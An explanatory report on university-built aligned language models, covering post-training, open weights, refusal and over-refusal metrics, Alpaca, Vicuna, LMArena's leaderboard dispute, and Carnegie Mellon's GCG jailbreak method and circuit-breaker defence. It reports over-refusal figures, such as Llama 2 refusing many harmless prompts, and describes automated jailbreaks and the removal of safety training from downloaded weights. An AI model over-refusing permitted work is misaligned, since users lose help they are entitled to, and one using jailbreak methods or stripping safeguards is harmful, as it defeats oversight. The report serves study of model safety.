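# University labs as developers of deployable aligned models

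## What it takes to turn research into a usable aligned model

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers call a model aligned when they have trained it to act as they intend, which normally includes refusing requests for help with serious harm. People disagree about whose intentions should count. Companies build nearly all the models the public uses, but since 2023 a number of university groups have released their own models as well as publishing methods. A company or government often supplies the chips, money or hosting. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) was an early example, and K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi, appeared in September 2026.

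Such projects are a small part of the field. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, universities alone produced one, and other bodies produced two. The data come from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations; the 2025 figures use a snapshot from February 12, 2026. Epoch AI's list had no notable model from academia for 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The list is not exhaustive and can easily leave out a model that matters mainly to one country or to other researchers. Universities appear more often over a longer period. Between 2014 and 2025, Tsinghua and Stanford each contributed to 26 notable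 models and Carnegie Mellon to 25, compared with 191 for Google.

### From base model to assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the system around the model, release, and monitoring and updates. Pre-training needs the most computing power. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the examples better. For the largest systems, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions or to decline them.

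Post-training covers everything after pretraining and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including some refusals for safety. Preference training follows. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the preferences. They then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes for engineers.

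Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. A program can seldom check whether a refusal was right, so developers use a reward model or another language model to judge it, and that model's biases can pass into the training.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the time and money this work takes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, developed the Olmo 3 family of models with the University of Washington and other universities. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, or weights. About 56 days passed between the start of its training and the evaluation of its first reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. At $2 per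 GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pre-training and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

Those nine days included a lot of repeated work. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, then took another half-day to choose among the results. Unstable machines stretched preference training over several days. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips to produce an improved version. At the same hourly price, this would add roughly $226,000. These figures exclude the research on smaller models that produced the recipe.

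A research paper needs only part of this. A group with a new method of safety training can download a company's model, skipping data collection and pre-training, then run the method a few times and compare scores on public tests before and after. It needs some safety testing to have a result to report, but it can choose tests that suit its method. It doesn't need input and output filters, hosting, or a plan for handling new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse. A paper also usually records only one round of post-training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that commercial developers keep revising the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models, so post-training never quite finishes.

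How much a developer can fix after release depends on who holds the model. A developer who hosts it can monitor use, limit or cut off abusers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, points out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. A university that posts weights on a public site can post a corrected version later, but it cannot make anyone install it.

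### Open-weight and fully open models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it. The developer may keep the training data and training code private. A fully open model includes both, so outsiders could in principle rebuild it. Ettinger and colleagues also released the intermediate versions saved during training, and they class Olmo, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open.

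Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not the data itself, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this remains contested. Full openness is rare by any definition. Stanford HAI found that, of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had it under an open-source licence.

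Many users think the difference matters only to researchers. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members know what developers leave out, but they regard retraining a model from scratch as out of reach and see little practical value in the full pipeline for most end users. They judge openness by whether they get usable weights.

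Anyone who wants to check a developer's claims has more use for the training data. Test questions sometimes appear in that data, a problem known as contamination, which makes scores overstate what the model can do. Ettinger and colleagues cite cases in which contamination made reinforcement learning with spurious rewards look as effective as learning with correct ones. An outsider who has the data can search it for the test questions, but contamination is much harder to establish from the weights alone.

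With both kinds of release, safety training works for users who leave it in place, but anyone who has the weights can undo it by training the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as much easier than defeating the safeguards of a closed model.

### How a safety score comes about

Testers begin with a set of prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and collect the model's answers. A judge then labels each answer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or, very often, another language model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and had model judges choose one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Two rates follow from the labels:

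- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful prompt)

Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Model A refuses all 450. Model B refuses 190 of the harmful prompts, gives harmful answers to the other ten, and also refuses ten of the harmless ones. On the harmful prompts alone, A scores 100% for safety and B scores 95%. But A is unusable because its over-refusal rate is 100%, compared with 4% for B.

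Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this argument early in *XSTest*, and wrote a test with those proportions to catch milder cases. Its harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

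Newer models vary just as widely. These are some of Al Hasan and Biswas's results on OR-Bench, a test built around borderline prompts, rounded to one decimal place:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata (7B) | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both measures and Qwen does well on both. Across all 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), so a high refusal rate was almost useless as a sign of safety. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The two tests used different models and prompts, and they may also score safety differently, since Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a harmful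 prompt as safe even when the model does not refuse. It is still unclear how often safety training has to reduce helpfulness, but both results are reasons to report the two rates together.

A model's measured safety can depend as much on the evaluator as on the model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators from published research to the same answers. Of Llama-3's 520 answers to one automated jailbreak attack, the widely used HarmBench classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks, OpenAI's moderation tool 7.7%, and one of the researchers, labelling by hand, 5.0%. HarmBench ranked Llama-2 as weaker than Llama-3 and the moderation tool ranked them the other way round, though only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

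Some of the disagreement was plain error. The moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Most of what HarmBench missed was fake news and fake reviews, where it is less clear what should count as harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two model judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate on a hate-speech test was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Model judges are even less reliable under deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them on average only slightly better than chance. An over-refusal figure is therefore fairly solid evidence, but a low harmful-compliance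 figure from a single model judge is weak evidence, especially when two models differ by only a percentage point or two.

### What universities have and what they lack

Universities have people who invent methods, students to try them out, and freedom to publish results that embarrass a company. *XSTest*, by researchers at Bocconi, Oxford and Stanford, influenced two companies' products, though the researchers hadn't trained a model of their own. Meta dropped Llama 2's original system prompt in response to the paper and other criticism, and Mistral produced a version with a safety prompt shortly after the researchers shared how its model had behaved.

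Computing power is the obvious shortage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that a typical respondent to a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of the 2025 language-processing papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. Four H100s, if they could hold the model at all, would need about 39 years to do the same work, and more than six years for the post-training alone. National facilities help, but unevenly. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the country's shared resources.

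*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also notes that academics have often worked inventively within these limits and come up with ideas that later scaled. Fine-tuning a small existing model costs far less than building a new one. But a good idea tested on four chips still needs more work before it becomes a model that a hospital or a ministry could run.

University labs also lack usage data and people to maintain a model, two shortages that get less attention. Companies with popular products can improve their models by studying what people ask and where the models fail, but a lab without a public service has no such record. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a median of five authors per accepted paper and a median project length of 123 days. That is reasonable for a paper, but it leaves nobody responsible for answering bug reports two years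 later, when the students have graduated.

A university generally has to find a partner to release a deployable model, meaning one with the licence, documentation and safety testing that others need to use it in practice. Separate studies have examined whether a partner's money changes what academics study and report.

### Five questions to ask of a university model

1. Who paid? Donated chips and cloud credits count, and so does state money.
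2. Who chose the safety goals? Somebody decides which requests the model should refuse. A group that starts from a company's finished model inherits some of that company's decisions. Al Hasan and Biswas found refusal habits steadier within model families than between them, although with so few generations per family the pattern fell short of statistical significance.
3. Who ran the tests? The answer covers the choice of prompts and judge as well as who pressed the button, and whether over-refusal was part of the test.
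4. What did the developers release: a paper, a hosted service, weights, or the data and code too?
5. Who maintains the model afterwards? For a hosted model it should be possible to name an organisation. For a set of downloaded weights the honest answer may be whoever downloaded them.

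## Alpaca, Vicuna and Arena: from student projects to a company that ranks models

### Alpaca

Five Stanford students and three professors released Alpaca on March 13, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. University researchers wanted to study why such assistants made up facts and produced toxic text, but the capable ones belonged to companies. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* as a rough equivalent on an academic budget. They needed a strong base model and a large set of instructions with good answers. They used LLaMA, which Meta had just released to researchers, as the base model and got the instructions and answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

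The Alpaca team used a method called self-instruct, whose inventors had written 175 example instructions and answers by hand. The team put examples from this set into prompts, asked text-davinci-003 to write more instructions like them, and had it answer the new ones. This produced about 52,000 examples for less than $500 in fees. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to imitate the answers took three hours on eight A100 GPUs, which would have cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

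The five students then judged answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The result surprised the team, who also warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the two models may not have been as evenly matched as the score suggests. Alpaca also seemed more prone to making things up than text-davinci-003, the model whose outputs it was trained on. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

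The $600 paid only for the last step. Meta had paid to train LLaMA, and OpenAI had paid to train the model that wrote the examples. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors. Taori and colleagues cited both restrictions as reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research, and added that they had "not designed adequate safety measures".

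The Alpaca team put two safeguards on its public demo. A filter blocked whatever OpenAI's moderation tool flagged under OpenAI's usage policies, so OpenAI had chosen whatever safety goals the demo had. The team also watermarked the output with a statistical pattern that let others detect, with some probability, that Alpaca had written it. Neither safeguard was part of the model, and the team acknowledged that people could bypass both once they had the weights or had trained their own copy.

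The team later closed the demo, writing that it had mostly served its purpose and citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They had published the recipe, the 52,000 examples and the code from the start, and had asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. They argued that the recipe was so simple that withholding the rest would prevent little harm. Nobody maintained Alpaca as a product. As of May 2025, its code had last been changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of public software.

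### Vicuna and GPT-4 as judge

Vicuna followed on March 30, 2023. It was developed by LMSYS, a research collective with members from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego. They started from the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. According to The Decoder's *Vicuna*, they trained it on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. The requests in these conversations came from real people, whereas Alpaca's were machine-written. Any refusals were ChatGPT's, so Vicuna could adopt some of OpenAI's decisions about what to decline without anyone at a university making those decisions.

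LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported a training cost of about $300. The group released code and weights for non-commercial use but, according to the original announcement, had no plans to release the conversations.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, and paying people to compare chatbots is slow, so LMSYS used GPT-4 as the judge. By GPT-4's scores, Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and beat LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. LMSYS put an asterisk beside these figures and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which later developed the K2 models, took part in the collaboration. Its article *Collaboration releases Vicuna* still presented the 90% figure as a demonstration that a language model did not have to be enormous to be good.

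Model judges have several well-known biases. They may favour an answer because of its position, often the one they read first. They tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing, and text written by themselves or closely related models. They can also miss errors in maths and reasoning that they would not make when solving the problem themselves. A tester can reduce position bias by asking for each judgement twice, with the answers swapped, and counting only consistent verdicts. The preferences for longer answers and for text from related models are harder to remove. The preference for related models was especially likely to affect Vicuna's score, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and GPT-4, the judge, came from the same company. The 90% figure was therefore weak evidence about Vicuna's quality and no evidence about its safety.

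### How votes become a ranking

LMSYS soon replaced the model judge with votes from the public. In the spring of 2023 it opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt and see answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and the site records the result, called a battle. Because visitors write their own prompts, contamination is less of a problem than with a fixed test.

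Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena first used Elo ratings, as chess does, and later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on their two strengths:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. A's strength is then 60/40 = 1.5 times B's, and B's is 75/25 = 3 times C's. If C's strength is 1, B's is 3 and A's is 4.5. A and C have never met, but the formula predicts that A would win 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of their battles.

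Arena publishes each model's strength as a score on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so a model with strength π scores 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. With C's score fixed at 1,000, B scores 1,191 and A scores 1,261.

Now suppose A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 70. No three strengths fit all three results exactly, so the method uses the strengths that make the whole set of votes most likely. A drops to 1,188 and B to 1,150. B loses 41 points without another battle because C turned out stronger than the earlier votes implied.

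Small gaps on this scale mean little to a user. A model 17 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their battles, and one 100 points ahead about 64%. The method also depends on three conditions that a busy website can fail to meet: the battles must be a fair sample of each model's performance, chains of opponents must connect all the models, and the kinds of question must stay roughly the same over time. If the questions change, a win from 2023 will be a poor guide to a model's chances in 2025.

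Even a well-fitted score measures only which answers visitors liked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes preference leaderboards as measuring how persuasive an answer is to typical users on typical queries, and contrasts this with performance in long, consequential tasks. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, is harsher, saying that voters skim for a couple of seconds and then choose the longer answer with more headings and bullet points. Surge competes with Arena for customers, so it has a reason to say this, but model judges share the bias towards length that it describes. LMArena, as the project became known, has worked on statistical corrections for style and sentiment, which can adjust for formatting but cannot establish whether a confident answer was true or a refusal justified.

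### From research project to company

LMSYS moved the leaderboard to a separate website in September 2024. It said in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the project had matured and that the move would give it "more independence". Seven months later, the project became a company. LMArena explained that some of the team had recently graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the project, and that a company would bring the resources to rebuild the site, which had many bugs. It promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disadvantage any provider. It also admitted that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model", though it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation.

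The founders were two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who had advised the project and had earlier co-founded the software company Databricks. The company allowed the leaderboard to keep its maintainers after they graduated. By then Alpaca had no maintainers, and LMSYS had last updated Vicuna in August 2023. Gray Swan, a safety company from Carnegie Mellon, is a similar spin-off, though the students' company at Berkeley kept the leaderboard and not Vicuna.

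Investors have put in $450 million over three rounds:

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| Series A, January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| Series B, October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

Chowdhry (2025) reported the seed round in *LMArena*, and the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)* gives its valuation. The figures for the latest round come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UC Investments manages the University of California system's assets (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026), so the university where the project began has a financial interest in the company's growth.

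The company took its present name, Arena, on January 28, 2026. Its first paid product, AI Evaluations, launched in September 2025 and gives customers detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the second figure extrapolates a recent rate to a full year and does not represent a year's contracted income. Sacra, an investment research firm, says the bill grows with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer runs.

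Arena says its customers are model labs, enterprises and developers, but does not publish a list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the labs on the public leaderboard also pay for private evaluations, so even the appearance of influence could damage the trust the business depends on. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply human labels for post-training. Arena is therefore paid to help improve models as well as to rank them. Since February 2026, an Arena programme has also funded independent academic research on evaluation.

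By June 2026 the site had more than ten million users a month and had collected over 82 million votes. Volunteers cast those votes, and the company sells analysis of them.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

The first serious dispute over the ranking came in April 2025, the month the company was founded. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick overtook GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version and said it would update its rules.

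Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the trouble went well beyond one model. They combined several sources covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, including a sample of 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves to see which unnamed models were being tested. Eight of the 13 authors worked at the AI company Cohere or its research lab, and the others at universities and Ai2. The paper discloses that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and that the study began when Cohere staff thought visitors were seeing one of them too rarely. LMArena also had a stake in the dispute, since it had investors to satisfy. It answered the paper point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

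Singh and colleagues found that some providers were testing many unreleased versions of their models at once, under false names, and did not have to publish the scores. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. They found none from an academic lab and concluded that only some providers knew they could test this way.

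LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, submitted for their own experiments, and said Cohere had never submitted any before. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues cannot show that LMArena deliberately kept the option from academics, but a provider that doesn't know it may submit multiple versions gains little from being allowed to.

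Every score contains some luck, so a provider that privately tests N versions and publishes only the best is partly selecting the luckiest. Its published score will be too high on average: E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ], where β̂ₖ is the measured score of version k. This selection breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption of a fair sample.

The paper's estimates of the size of the effect are less certain. In one place it gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was chosen arbitrarily and determines the result. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

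Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena said that the identical pair's margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, but a provider allowed to keep only the higher score benefits from the noise. The identical models had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If a provider submitted 27 identical models with 95% margins of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of 53%, which could move a model several places up the table while making almost no difference to anyone using it.

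New votes after release remove that part of the gain, but not the benefit of choosing a version that voters really do prefer. LMArena sees this as the purpose of the service, since a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting, because a developer can choose a version that suits Arena's visitors and gain little elsewhere. More votes will not settle their disagreement, which is about whether pleasing those visitors is a good enough measure of quality.

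Providers that serve their own models to Arena see every prompt sent to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic at 62.8%, which was 68 times that of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley together, even though Arena was Berkeley's own project.

LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because LMArena counted open-weight models, such as Llama, as well as fully open ones. The paper puts fully open models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. The distinction matters to universities because fully open models are the ones they can study most thoroughly.

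Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. LMArena said it deliberately showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it had stated this in its policy. This is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it also lets leading companies collect more of the data that could help them stay ahead.

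To measure what Arena data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to one from Llama 3.1 8B. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% at 70%, a relative gain of 112% over no Arena data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% at 30% and 65.9% at 70%.

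LMArena answered that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, and ArenaHard is subject to the usual biases of model judges. But its results have closely tracked the live ranking, with a correlation of 98.6%, and the flat MMLU scores suggest that the model learned little beyond what Arena's users like. A live test is harder to train for than a fixed one, but past prompts are still useful preparation because some of them recur. Of the prompts in the paper's December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

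LMArena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that the site had almost stopped showing to visitors, often without telling the developer. This had happened to 89% of fully open models and 80% of proprietary ones. To test whether this affected rankings, they simulated four models while the mix of questions changed. Retiring one halfway through changed the order of all four, because its old results still counted but it could no longer be tested on the new questions. In its reply, LMArena didn't contest the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

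The exchange casts doubt on the largest point estimates in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but leaves its account of the incentives largely intact. The paper was later presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Private tests and selective reporting can make a model look better than it is on any benchmark. K2-Think, a model from MBZUAI, later drew similar complaints about contamination and selective comparison.

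### What changed by late 2026

Arena adopted several of the paper's recommendations at least in part. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks a score as preliminary if the votes date from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had at first done this only when a provider had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena now lists retired models publicly. It also closed the gap that Meta had used. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

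Singh and colleagues had put two other demands first. They wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. A provider may still test as many unreleased versions as the system can handle, withdraw any of them, and see the results in private. Arena also gives the provider the conversations to help it improve the model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules that also covers AI agents, keeps the same arrangement. By contrast, nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

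The direction of change is less clear for access to data. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that from July 2025 the company would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policy promises "a fraction of the data collected from the platform" and says that this is enough for an audit. That fraction may still include every vote that counts towards the ranking, but the policy no longer explicitly promises this.

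The company is also relying less on votes alone. Its newer leaderboards rank agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, on measures such as how often a model's commands fail. In October 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explained a change to that measure to "the community and our customers", and in November Arena reorganised the agent leaderboard into six indexes, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Such measures depend on Arena's choice of what to count rather than on whether a visitor enjoyed the answer.

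*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* reports that Arena launched an Alignment Index alongside its October funding round. The index is meant to show where models depart from human values in practical use. Arena has to decide which values count and what a departure looks like, and its customers include the developers of the models it scores. The 2023 demo of Alpaca left those decisions to OpenAI's usage policies.

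## Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan: a safety method that became a product

In 2023 a team that included Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University invented GCG, a method that writes jailbreaks automatically. They got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes, as The Bradford Era (2024) reported. The people behind the attack later founded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and sells protection against them. Like Arena, it is a university spin-off, but it also built its own model, Cygnet, around a safety method its founders had published.

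### How circuit breakers work

Safety training usually teaches a model to open its answer with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model past those first words, the model often continues, because it can still write the rest. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) proposed interrupting the harmful answer itself, whatever the prompt. Nine of the paper's ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, three listed Carnegie Mellon, and three listed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

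Each layer of a model turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The list is like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the arrow's direction carries much of the meaning. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to turn the arrows for harmful text in a new direction, so that later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer. The training leaves the arrows for other text unchanged.

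The method needs two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, the team had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers, then removed anything too similar to the prompts in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. A model that already refuses such requests would never reach the harmful part, so for those models the team used only the answers. The retain set holds text the model should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, prompts from the over-refusal test *XSTest* and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals.

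Let h be the original model's representation of a piece of harmful text, and h′ the new model's representation of the same text. Let r and r′ be the same pair for text from the retain set. Training tries to minimise this loss:

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ × ‖r − r′‖

where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The new model begins as an exact copy, so the cosine starts at 1, and training turns h′ away from h. Once the arrows are at right angles, the first term is zero and turning h′ further doesn't reduce it. The second term is the distance between r and r′, which penalises any change in how the model handles ordinary text.

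The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training. At step t of T, c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = αt/2T, where α is a constant that the team set to 10 for Llama 3. Early training therefore concentrates on the harmful text, and by the last step the two terms have equal weight.

Suppose the representations have two dimensions and training is halfway through, when c₁ is 7.5 and c₂ is 2.5. If h = (5, 0) and training has moved h′ to (3, 4), their cosine is 15/25 = 0.6. Suppose also that r = (1, 2) and r′ has drifted to (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. The loss is then 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. If h′ moves on to (0, 5), the cosine falls to zero and the loss drops to 1.25. The only way to reduce it further is to bring r′ back towards (1, 2).

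The procedure took 150 steps and 20 minutes on a single A100 chip, about a dollar's worth of computing, so almost any university lab could repeat it. When the circuit breaker works, the model may produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal. The team suggested detecting the nonsense and showing the user a message in its place.

### What the tests found

The team gave each model HarmBench's harmful requests, first unaltered and then under nine kinds of attack. HarmBench's classifier labelled the answers, and the team checked its labels by hand. To measure over-refusal, they used 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. MT-Bench and Open LLM test general ability. For comparison, the team included adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand examples of a particular attack.

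| Model | Harmful answers, average | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Open LLM average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4% | 2.0% |
| Mistral, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3% | 6.2% |
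| Cygnet | 0.8% | 8.21 | 71.9% | – |

Circuit breakers cut harmful answers by about 90% for both models with little loss of general ability on average, though each model lost around two points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The adversarially trained Mistral did better than the circuit-breaker version against GCG, the attack used in its training (7.8% compared with 11.2%), but worse in eight of the ten conditions. This supports the team's argument for targeting the harmful output instead of each attack in turn. The most effective attack on the circuit-breaker Mistral still succeeded 23.3% of the time.

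Llama 3 refused more of the 500 harmless requests after the change, 31 compared with 11 before it. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 103.

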